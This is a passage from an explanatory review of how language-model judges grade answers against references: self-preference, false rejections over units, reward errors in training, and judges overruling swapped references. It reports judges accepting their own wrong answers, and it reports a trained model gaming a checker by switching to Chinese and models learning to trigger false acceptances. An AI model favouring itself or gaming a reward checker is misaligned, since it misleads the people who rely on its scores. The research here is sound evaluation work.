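The difference between 0.69 and 0.61 is not statistically significant, but both are very far from the result with wrong references. Krumdick and colleagues therefore argue that correctness matters more than human authorship, and that developers can have people verify a model's answers instead of writing their own. This saves work only on questions that the model gets right. Someone would still have to write answers for the 61 questions where GPT-4o had no verified answer, and a judge is most likely to need a reference on those questions.

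The earlier table suggests that correctness is not quite the whole explanation. Even on questions a judge had answered correctly, using its own answer as the reference led to lower agreement than using the human reference, and this held for all five judges. The difference was 0.20 for both Llama and Phi-4, more than their margins of error can explain. One likely reason is that the annotators worked from the human references. A judge given the same text can agree with them about which steps a response needs, as well as about the final answer.

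In the row for random references, the overall kappa of 0.50 is higher than the kappa for either group. This need not be a mistake, because the overall kappa is not an average of the two. It can be higher than both when one group has mostly correct responses and the other mostly wrong ones. In the following invented example, the judge is right 82% of the time in both groups.

| | Questions the judge could answer | Questions it could not answer | Both together |
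|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct responses | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct responses accepted | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Wrong responses accepted | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

Within each group, a grader could agree with the labels fairly often just by favoring the more common verdict, so 82% accuracy gives a lower kappa there than across both groups combined, where the labels are evenly split. The published row is therefore possible, and GPT-4o's results without a reference have the same pattern, with 0.47 overall but 0.46 and 0.16 in the two groups. The difference between random references (0.50) and none (0.46) is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that unrelated text helps.

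Wrong references lowered kappa on questions the judge could answer, from 0.56 without a reference to 0.22. On questions it could not answer, kappa was 0.22 without a reference and 0.24 with a wrong one, because the judge was already close to guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

### Errors, self-preference and overruling

Krumdick and colleagues also counted false acceptances and false rejections under each condition. Wrong references caused very many false rejections but few false acceptances, as expected when two wrong answers seldom agree. Random references did not have this effect, presumably because a judge can detect that an answer about loan ratios is unrelated to a telephone lease.

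Under every condition, the judges also accepted wrong responses more often, on average, when they had written those responses themselves. The gap was especially large when they had no reference or used one they had written. When a judge grades its own wrong response against its own reference, the two nearly always agree, so the reference supports the wrong answer. Without a reference, the judge may accept the same faulty reasoning that led it to the wrong answer.

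Human references reduced the overall error rate and this self-preference, but some self-preference remained. Badshah and Sajjad had similarly found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), a study of short factual questions. Models that had failed a question could still grade answers to it accurately. Self-preference matters when some of the models being compared are from the same family as the judge, because a bias toward that family can change the ranking. Krumdick and colleagues warn that using a model's own answers as references can increase its self-preference, so even verified answers from the judge may be a worse choice than human ones for such comparisons.

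A judge that strictly followed a wrong reference would reject nearly every response, and kappa would be close to 0. Kappa was actually 0.21, so the judges must have been more likely to accept correct responses than wrong ones despite the reference. In one case, the wrong reference swapped the definitions of annuities (products that pay a steady income) and IRAs (American retirement accounts). GPT-4o's prompt stated that the reference was always correct, but GPT-4o pointed out the errors and accepted a correct response by Phi-4.

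Krumdick and colleagues found several cases of a judge overruling a bad reference, all from GPT-4o. To do this, the judge needs knowledge of the subject and must rely on it over its instructions. Overruling is harmful when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that scores become unreliable when a reference conflicts with the judge's own answer.

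### Other languages and newer judges

This study used judges from 2024 and questions in English. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports experiments in three languages. The experiments first tested the judges' knowledge of the task they were grading, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers, as GPT-4 had on MT-Bench.

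Adding reference information changed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, though the changes were not necessarily improvements. If all the changes were right at that rate, the judge must originally have been wrong at least 85% of the time. That could happen if it had accepted nearly all of a weak model's wrong answers, but it would be unusual. Kranti and Vajjala compared a subset of the results with human annotations and found that the changes generally matched human judgment. They recommend grading a sample with references first to find out whether a judge is reliable enough to grade the rest without them.

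Newer models can answer more finance questions than 2024 models could, so they should need a reference less often on BFF-Bench. References still help on harder material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy on single-answer questions was 0.919 with the reference and 0.645 with no reference or other supporting material.

### What the labels leave out

Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to grade only against the reference, "as if the reference is correct", even if they found an error in it. Annotators were to mark a response incorrect if either its final answer or its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference. They could forgive rounding differences and missing details that were not crucial.

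These rules make the labels more consistent, but they could also lead an annotator to mark a valid alternative answer as incorrect. If a judge given the reference also rejected that answer, the two would agree and kappa would rise. A judge that had no reference and correctly accepted the answer would appear to have made a false acceptance. The study therefore cannot measure how often references cause judges to reject valid alternatives, and some of the apparent benefit of human references may come from annotators and judges making the same mistake.

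Even the lease question may have a valid alternative answer. According to the gold answer, IFRS 16 permits the simplified treatment, so a company may instead follow the standard's general rule and record the lease as an asset and a liability. That method needs an interest rate, and the question doesn't give one, which strongly suggests that the simplified treatment is intended. But a response that assumed a reasonable rate and followed the general rule would be sound accounting, even though it would not match $7,875.

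Another question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of a class of securities worth $183.16 million, backed by assets appraised at $550.75 million, where the sponsor must retain 5% of the risk. The gold answer subtracts the retained $20.35 million from the appraised value before dividing, and gets 34.53%. The usual definition divides by the full appraised value, which gives 33.26%, and the gold answer to the follow-up question uses this method. A response that used the usual definition for the first question would fail. The follow-up answer also gives the result of its division as 33.24%. This error is too small to affect grading, but it shows that errors can survive repeated checks by experts.

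The dropped responses may have included other useful cases. Krumdick and colleagues excluded 14% of all responses because the annotators reached no clear majority, and the share was 16% for finance but only 5% for the MT-Bench questions. Annotators might split on a correct response that handles a problem differently from the gold answer.

Judges given verified GPT-4o answers as references agreed with the annotators at 0.61, against 0.46 without a reference, even though the annotators had not worked from those answers. So most of the improvement does not depend on the judge and the annotators seeing the same text. However, the GPT-4o answers had passed a check against the human reference, including its steps, so they probably use the same methods. They cannot stand in for a correct answer that takes a different approach.

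Human graders who have a reference can apply it less strictly than a judge does. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Two of the researchers graded the same answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents available, and their grades agreed closely (kappa = 0.88).

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
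| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge rejected 15% of the answers that the humans accepted (10.8 out of 72.0) and accepted only 3% of those they rejected (0.9 out of 28.0). It would therefore give a score of 62.1% to a model that the humans scored at 72.0%. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the judge required. No run withheld the official answers, so it is unclear whether they made the judge strict or it would have rejected vague answers anyway.

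## Short answers with a key and the correct responses that get rejected

For many test questions, the answer key is only a number, a name or a phrase, without the working that the finance references included. A capable judge gets most verdicts right on these questions but still rejects some correct responses, usually because their units or level of detail differ from the key's. In two audits by human checkers, judges rejected between zero and about 15% of correct responses.

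### How a correct response can differ from the key

The table gives an invented example of each of the main differences.

| Difference | Question | Key | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notation | What is the chance that a fair coin lands heads? | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Units | How much does the pen cost? | $5 | 500 cents |
| Detail | In which city is the Louvre? | Paris | Paris, on the right bank of the Seine |
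| Another correct answer | Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903? | Henri Becquerel | Marie Curie |

Differences in notation are the easiest to handle, because 1/2 equals 0.5 whatever the question is. How to grade units depends on the question. If the question is how many dollars the pen costs, "5" is a complete response, and a judge that requires the key's unit will falsely reject it. If the question is only how much the pen costs, "5" could mean dollars or cents. A judge that ignores units will falsely accept "5 cents", which has the right number but the wrong unit.

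Detail can be missing as well as added. If the key were "Paris, France", the response "Paris" would still be correct.

Marie Curie shared the 1903 prize with Becquerel and her husband Pierre, but the key doesn't include this. The judge can accept her name only if it knows she shared the prize and its prompt lets it use that knowledge. Some prompts forbid that. Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, told their judge for factual questions to ignore its own knowledge and check only whether the response gave the answer in the key. A judge that rejects Marie Curie under this instruction is following it correctly. The error is in the key, and listing all three winners there would fix it.

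### Disagreements over units

Goldie and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions in several steps with a search engine or a calculator, and used other models to judge its answers. To choose a judge for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they checked 100 verdicts from each of three models by hand. In a typical problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the correct answer is the total she sold, 72.

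| Judge | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

Every error involved units. The judges could evidently compare the numbers, but Gemma was too lenient about the units and GPT-4o too strict.

Goldie and colleagues do not state the denominators of these rates. If they are shares of all 100 verdicts, the judges made 15, 10 and 4 errors. But a false acceptance rate normally means the share of wrong responses that a judge accepts. If 27 of the 100 responses were wrong, 4 false acceptances would round to 15% and 1 would round to 4%, so Gemini would have made only three fewer false acceptances than Gemma. The sample is small even if the denominator is 100. Ten errors in 100 have a 95% interval of about 5% to 17%, and zero errors are compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

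On that reading, a model that answered 70 of 100 questions correctly would score 85 with Gemma as the judge, 74 with Gemini and 60 with GPT-4o. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even with the same questions and key. Comparing models under a single judge is safer. Goldie and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4o gave one model a higher score than another, Gemma did too. They chose Gemini for the math problems despite its higher cost.

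Goldie and colleagues' math prompt already included one remedy, a rule that the same answer can be written in several ways, with "10", "10.00", "$10" and "$10.00" listed as equivalent. They do not say whether the audit used this prompt. If it did, the rule did not stop GPT-4o from rejecting correct answers over units, and it may have encouraged Gemma to ignore units, because the examples treat the dollar sign as optional. They did not compare the judges with and without the rule, so its effect is unknown. A more careful rule might let a response omit a unit that the question supplies, and use a different unit only if the quantity stays the same.

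Answers that were names or phrases caused less trouble. Goldie and colleagues checked 100 of Gemma's verdicts on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, such as which company published both *The Scorch Trials* and *The Death Cure*. Gemma's false acceptance rate was 4% and its false rejection rate was 1%, which they considered good enough to use this cheaper judge. But the human checkers probably worked from the same key, so if Gemma rejected a correct answer that was missing from the key, they would not have counted it as a false rejection.

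### Official replies as keys

A longer key contains more details that a response can differ from. The fire-safety questions in *Beyond Case Law* came from a South Korean government petition portal, and the keys were the National Fire Agency's official replies, which averaged 278 characters. When GPT-4o graded its own answers in this study, it rejected 15% of those that humans accepted, which lowered its score from 72.0% to 62.1%.

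After reviewing individual cases, the researchers attributed most of these false rejections to responses that were more detailed than the brief official answers, though some responses may have been rejected because they were vague. The prompt told the judge to accept an answer that was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". The judge could reasonably reject a vague answer under this rule, but the rule gives no reason to reject extra detail.

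In one case, someone asked whether any parts of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could do without fire detectors. The official reply was that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places such as barns, where air flows in from outside, and that the person should ask the local fire station about the details. GPT-4o answered with a list of eight exemptions, including those for barns, bathrooms and places containing corrosive gas. The judge rejected this answer, but the humans accepted it.

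The humans' verdict is also questionable, because most of the listed exemptions have little to do with a ramp and the reader has to work out which one applies. A stricter human grader might have agreed with the judge, which would put the actual rate of false rejections below 15%. The researchers label another example as a false acceptance, meaning that the judge accepted the response and the humans rejected it, but their explanation criticizes the judge for being too strict about a missing keyword.

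One possible remedy is to penalize a response only if it contradicts the key. The list of exemptions would then pass, because it includes the official one and doesn't contradict the key. But "it depends on the regulations" doesn't contradict the key either, so the judge would also have to check that the response answers the question. The researchers suggested varying the prompt or combining several judges, but they tested neither those ideas nor this rule.

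The judge's error rates also affect comparisons between models. Its sensitivity was 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and its specificity 27.1/28.0 = 0.968, so Youden's J was about 0.82. In the study's main results, with the relevant legal documents in the prompt, the judge gave GPT-4o a score of 59.0% and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, 18.0%. Correcting these scores with the formula from the first section gives

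GPT-4o: (0.590 − 0.032)/0.818 = 0.68

Qwen3-8B: (0.180 − 0.032)/0.818 = 0.18

Correcting for the judge's errors widens the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B from 41 points to 50. GPT-4o gives many correct answers that the judge can wrongly reject, while Qwen3-8B gives so few that occasional false acceptances offset the false rejections. The researchers measured the judge's error rates only on GPT-4o's answers, so the corrected score for Qwen3-8B is less certain.

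### String parsing, a trained matcher and a judge

The usual alternative to a judge for short answers is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the key. Such programs reject many more correct responses than a good judge does. Before training, Goldie and colleagues' model scored 69% on 1,500 GSM8K questions with Gemini as the judge, but only 0.34 on a measure of word overlap with the key. After training, it scored 77% and 0.50, a gain of 8 points with the judge and 16 on word overlap. Part of the larger gain may come from the model learning to write answers that look more like the key.

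Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, compared three kinds of grader on a much larger scale. They had 36 models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters answer questions from 15 test sets. The questions involved multiple choice, finding information in a passage, or math. They prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer.

The string parser extracted whatever followed those words. For multiple-choice questions it then required an exact match, for questions about a passage it measured word overlap, and for math it used a program that recognizes equal expressions. The trained matcher was a small language model with 210 million parameters that takes a question, a key and a response and outputs the probability that the response is correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained it on about a million labeled examples. The judges were general-purpose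 models that received the same three texts and replied "True" or "False".

The table shows how often each grader's verdict agreed with the study's labels. The last four rows are simple averages across the individual test sets.

| Grader | Multiple choice | Passage | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| String parser | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.3% |
| Trained matcher (210 million parameters) | 97.7% | 89.2% | 93.9% |
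| Qwen-3 0.6B as judge | 55.3% | 69.3% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B after training on the matcher's data | 92.6% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Gemma-3 12B as judge | 97.4% | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen-3 14B as judge | 98.0% | 84.5% | 94.9% |

The matcher did about as well as judges more than 50 times its size. The smallest judge was worse than the string parser in every category until it received the same training as the matcher, so a language model is not always the better grader. Among the judges without this training, accuracy stopped improving at around 10 billion parameters, and letting them reason before giving a verdict did not help. With a short key in the prompt, the task seems to require little more than careful reading.

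The study doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, but it compares the scores models received from the string parser with scores based on the labels. A lower score from the parser means that false rejections outnumbered false acceptances. Gemma-3 4B lost 31 points on questions about a passage. The parser almost always found its final answer, but the answer was often too wordy to match the key. Llama-3 70B lost 30 points on math because it often failed to use the required format, so the parser found nothing to compare.

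Because these losses varied so much between models, they changed the ranking. Qwen-3 32B lost 24 points on multiple-choice questions and fell about 18 places out of 36. Gemma-3 4B rose 6 places on the same questions, although its score barely changed.

The matcher has to check the parser's rejections to recover the correct responses among them. Using the matcher only when the parser cannot find an answer saves computation, but this raised accuracy on questions about a passage only from 73.0% to 75.2%, because most of the parser's errors there came after it had successfully extracted the answer.

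Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a matcher that saw only the key and the response, not the question. Its accuracy stayed at 93.9% on math but fell from 89.2% to 84.2% on questions about a passage, so designs such as SAGE-QA probably lose accuracy by withholding the question from the judge.

The labels came from another model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which also had the key. Eleven people checked a sample, and their 3,212 labels agreed with Nemotron's 97.5% of the time. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a formula for estimating a grader's accuracy against human labels, A_H, from its accuracy against Nemotron's labels, A_S, and the agreement rate ρ:

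A_H = (2ρ − 1)A_S + 1 − ρ

With ρ = 0.975, the matcher's 97.7% on multiple-choice questions becomes 95.3%, and the parser's 73.0% on questions about a passage becomes 71.9%. The formula assumes that whether a grader agrees with Nemotron is unrelated to whether Nemotron agrees with people. This is doubtful for ambiguous answers, which made up a third of the disagreements between Nemotron and the human checkers. The matcher also learned from Nemotron's labels, which could give it an advantage in a test that uses them. These problems could explain differences of one or two points between the matcher and the large judges, but not the large gap between the parser and the better graders.

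The matcher is a sensible choice for someone who grades millions of English answers to questions like these. It takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on an ordinary laptop processor, and 100,000 training examples were enough for multiple-choice and math questions. However, it needs training examples that reflect how models actually write. A matcher trained only on responses with the "Final answer:" line was 84.3% accurate on free-form responses about a passage, compared with 91.6% for one trained on free-form responses.

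### Verdicts as training rewards

Developers also use these graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several responses to a question, a program or language-model judge compares each one with the key, and training makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. A false rejection during training makes the model less likely to give a correct answer, whereas in a test it lowers the model's score.

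A common training method called GRPO rewards each response relative to the others in its group. If r is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0, the training signal for a response is

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the key is 0.5 and a model writes eight responses. Two say 0.5, two say 1/2 and four are wrong. With a perfect checker, the verdicts have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so correct responses get a signal of +1 and wrong responses get −1. A checker that rejects fractions accepts only two responses. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43, so the decimals get +1.73 while the fractions get −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. If all the correct responses had been fractions, every verdict would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question.

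Gupta and Joshi, in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues, in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), measured an average recall (sensitivity) of 0.86 to 0.93 on math, but 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin tested four configurations of widely used math checkers on rewritten but mathematically identical answers. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

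In *TinyV* (2026), Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, not of correct responses. Cai and colleagues (2025) measured a false rejection rate of 10.4% for a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 problems, with no false acceptances. The two results are compatible, because if such a checker graded a model that was right 86% of the time, about 39% of its rejections would be correct responses.

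Replacing the program with a judge does not always help. Cai and colleagues also tested a language-model judge on MATH-500, and it accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. This gives the judge a Youden's J of 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the program. Gupta and Joshi explain that when errors are random, J also determines the strength of the training signal. Learning is slower when J is small, stops when J is zero, and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative.

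But false rejections based on notation or style are systematic, so a model can learn to avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. This kind of adaptation can raise the training reward without making the model better at the task.

False acceptances usually harm training more than false rejections do. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad et al., 2026) compared the two errors on programming tasks at the same J of 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for training without errors. False acceptances can do much more damage if the model learns to trigger them, and some judges accept empty responses even when they have the key. A judge as strict as GPT-4o was about units may therefore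 be a safer source of rewards than one as lenient as Gemma.

A second check by a language model can recover correct responses that a rule-based checker rejects. Xu and colleagues kept their rule-based checker and sent only its rejections to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This improved the results of the model being trained by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The second check can also accept wrong responses that the first had correctly rejected, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false acceptance rate is unreported.

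Better grading does not necessarily produce a much better model. In *xVerify* (2025), Chen and colleagues trained a checker that was far more accurate than a standard math program, but using it for rewards improved results by only 0.8 points. Results also improved only slightly when Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the key in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2026). However, their method rewarded the model according to the probability it gave to the key's answer, without using a judge, so the result is weak evidence of how adding answers would affect a judge.

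Incomplete keys can also mislead researchers about which answers are wrong. For *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang collected model answers that had been marked wrong to use as deliberately bad training labels. On inspection, 16.4% of them were correct, because the key was incomplete or the program had failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

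## Factual questions with deliberately swapped references

A judge that can answer a question itself can grade responses correctly without using the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested whether judges use the reference by replacing correct references with wrong ones and checking whether the verdicts changed to match. On science questions, 98.5% of GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the reference when it was correct, but 49.8% did when it was wrong. For GPT-5, the figures were 97.6% and 95.3%.

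### One question graded four ways

The researchers drew questions from four existing sets. They used about 1,000 each from SciQ, which covers science, and from NQ-Open and PopQA, which cover general knowledge. They used another 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. They tested thirteen judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families.

Each question has an original reference and a swapped reference that gives a different answer. GPT-4o wrote two responses to each question, one agreeing with each reference. Pairing each response with each reference gives four cases to grade. For example, when the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is the tiger Shere Khan and the swapped reference is the actor Bing Russell.

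| Reference | Response | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Mowgli's main enemy is Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Mowgli's main enemy is Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Mowgli's main enemy is Shere Khan | Incorrect |

The expected verdict depends only on whether the two names match, so the comparison is trivial. The judges used a grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The prompt defines a correct response as one that contains the important information in the reference and doesn't contradict it.

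Bing Russell is a random swap, meaning an answer of the same category, here a person, taken from another question in the set. The study also used plausible swaps, which are wrong answers that someone might believe. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap is Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, and the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps, and the researchers kept only those that all thirteen judges considered wrong.

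The main measure is the accuracy gap:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. The table gives accuracy on SciQ for six of the judges. Accuracy with the original references differs slightly between the two kinds of swap because each kind uses different wrong responses.

| Judge | Random swaps: original | Swapped | Plausible swaps: original | Swapped |
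|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

SciQ produced the largest gaps for most judges. With random swaps, GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points on SciQ, 37.3 on NQ-Open, 32.8 on FreshQA and 27.1 on PopQA.

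### Rejecting a match and accepting the truth

An accuracy of about 50% could come from guessing or from following a consistent rule. The next table shows how a judge that can answer every question correctly would perform under four different rules.

| The judge accepts a response if | Accuracy with correct references | False response that matches a wrong reference | True response that contradicts it | Accuracy with wrong references |
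|---|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the reference | 100% | Accepted | Rejected | 100% |
| It is true | 100% | Rejected | Accepted | 0% |
| It matches the reference and is true | 100% | Rejected | Rejected | 50% |
| It matches the reference or is true | 100% | Accepted | Accepted | 50% |

The study's detailed results show which rule each judge resembles. These are the two error rates on SciQ with random swaps.

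| Judge | Matching responses rejected | True responses accepted despite contradicting the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 85.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 7.3% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% |

Some of the detailed figures don't average exactly to the overall accuracies, but the differences are too small to affect the comparison.

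GPT-4o rejected about 86% of the responses in both cases, so with a wrong reference its verdict hardly depended on which response it was grading. If it had relied only on its own knowledge, it would have accepted the true responses. It behaved more like a judge that requires a response both to be true and to match the reference. The prompt may encourage this, because it allows a hedged response only if the response contains "no incorrect information or contradictions". A judge could read that as a reason to reject a false response even when it matches the reference.

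The small reasoning version of Qwen made the opposite error, accepting nearly all responses that matched the reference but also three quarters of the true responses that contradicted it. Qwen 2.5 72B came closest to judging by its own knowledge, since it accepted more of the true responses than of the matching ones.

GPT-5 and the two reasoning versions of Qwen, all trained to reason before answering, accepted more than 92% of matching responses. The other ten judges each accepted fewer than half.

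### Why judges override the reference

The researchers attribute the errors to the judge's parametric knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training rather than what its prompt contains. To test this, they asked each judge the questions directly, selected those where its answer differed from the original reference, and used that answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, this reduced the gap to nearly zero, so the judges could compare a response with a swapped reference when that reference matched their own answer.

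The same result shows that a judge doesn't always favor its own belief over the reference. On these questions, the original reference conflicted with the judge's answer, yet the judges did about as well with it as with their own answer. They may have been less confident in their answers to questions they had missed, and some of the conflicts were mild. For example, when asked for the word that means separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the reference was "separationism". The finance study also found that judges used expert references well on questions they could not answer.

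When a reference named a person, the researchers replaced it with one of the 50 people in PopQA whose Wikipedia pages had the most views or one of the 50 with the fewest. The gap was larger with the famous names for every judge tested. A model can have learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man, but it may have learned too little about an obscure person to do the same. On FreshQA, the gap was smaller for fast-changing facts than for permanent ones, which also suggests that judges follow the reference when their own knowledge is weak.

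Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the gap was 23.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 30.4 for the 32B version. A larger model may interpret the instructions better, but it has also learned more facts that can conflict with the reference.

### Changing the prompt

The researchers tried four other prompts with GPT-4o. In one, they warned the model that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to grade only by the reference. Another included worked examples. In one example, the reference and the response both named Joyce John II as the best goalkeeper, and the right verdict was "correct". The last two prompts used chain of thought, one with a single run and the other with a majority vote over several runs. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points.

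| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Chain of thought | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Chain of thought with majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction helped with random swaps but left a 34-point gap on SciQ. Examples of swapped references made almost no difference.

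Chain of thought nearly closed the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA, but widened it for random swaps on SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases in which chain of thought had turned a right verdict into a wrong one under random swaps, and in all of them the judge appealed to its own knowledge in its reasoning. In the *Jungle Book* example, the judge wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the response repeated the mistake and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the response. The reasoning models followed swapped references much better, probably because of how they were trained. Asking an older model to write out its reasoning does not reproduce this benefit.

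### Absurd references and mistaken ones

Real answer keys rarely contain anything as strange as Bing Russell in *The Jungle Book*, and a judge might reasonably treat such a reference as an error in the prompt. Plausible swaps are closer to the mistakes a person might make when writing a key, and they produced much smaller gaps. Llama 3.3 70B's gap fell from 59.8 points to 13.2 on SciQ, and it was only 0.2 on PopQA. However, GPT-4o still rejected 39.5% of the SciQ responses that matched a plausible swap.

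The researchers suggest that SciQ had the largest gaps because judges know stable scientific facts especially well. The absurdity of some swapped references may also contribute. Random swaps preserve only the answer's category, and many science answers, such as "volcanoes", are common nouns that fit none of the named categories. A random swap on SciQ could therefore replace a scientific term with a completely unrelated one, while PopQA usually replaces one person with another.

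Whether a judge should follow a wrong reference depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. If the evaluator wants to reward true responses, the expected verdicts for swapped references reverse, and a judge's accuracy becomes 100% minus the published figure. On SciQ with random swaps, this gives 64.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B, 50.2% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for GPT-5. GPT-4o does badly by either standard because it also rejects most true responses that contradict the reference.

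A judge that strictly follows references can make grading errors even when the references are correct. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that, on 624 answers, a judge restricted to the references was too strict 66 times and too lenient 5 times. Most of the overly strict grades came from incomplete references. The study concludes that the judge needs independent facts when the references don't settle the question.

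A judge's own knowledge sometimes improves the verdict. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error in a check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was based on the actress in the 2003 film. The response said that the boy and girl in the story have no names. Gemini ignored the reference and accepted this answer, which the researchers also found hard to fault.

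In other evaluations, the reference has to take priority. It may contain a fact that changed after the judge's training, or the test may measure whether a model can answer from a passage, whether or not the passage is true. In an example from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), a passage recommends treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question is whether home treatment is possible, and the gold answer is "Yes". A model repeated the passage's advice, and GPT-4o, as judge, rejected the response as harmful, although it was correct according to the passage. On 50 examples, kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the human graders and 0.90 between the humans. The sample is too small to establish a difference of that size, but the toothache example shows the same conflict between judge and reference.

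### How general the problem is

*Judging Against the Reference* describes the drop in accuracy as substantial for all judges, but GPT-5's largest gap across the four question sets and both kinds of swap was only 2.8 points. GPT-5 was the newest of the thirteen judges, so the failure may be much less common in current models.

Sun and colleagues are less optimistic and suggest that newer models could be more biased as judges. They base this on a test in which GPT-5.2 was told to answer questions using only a given passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted the model's knowledge than when the passage agreed with that knowledge. But answering questions is harder than checking whether two names match, so GPT-5's results as a judge are more relevant here.

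More recent judges have also handled false source material well. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn database facts into sentences, then had judges score how faithful the sentences were to those facts. They made some of the facts false by substituting random names, dates or places of the same type, much as in a random swap. Kimi K3 scored the sentences based on false facts only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.18 lower, but it also agreed less well with human graders. Kimi K3 still favored true material slightly compared with the human graders, scoring 0.35 points above them on true facts and 0.16 above them on false ones.

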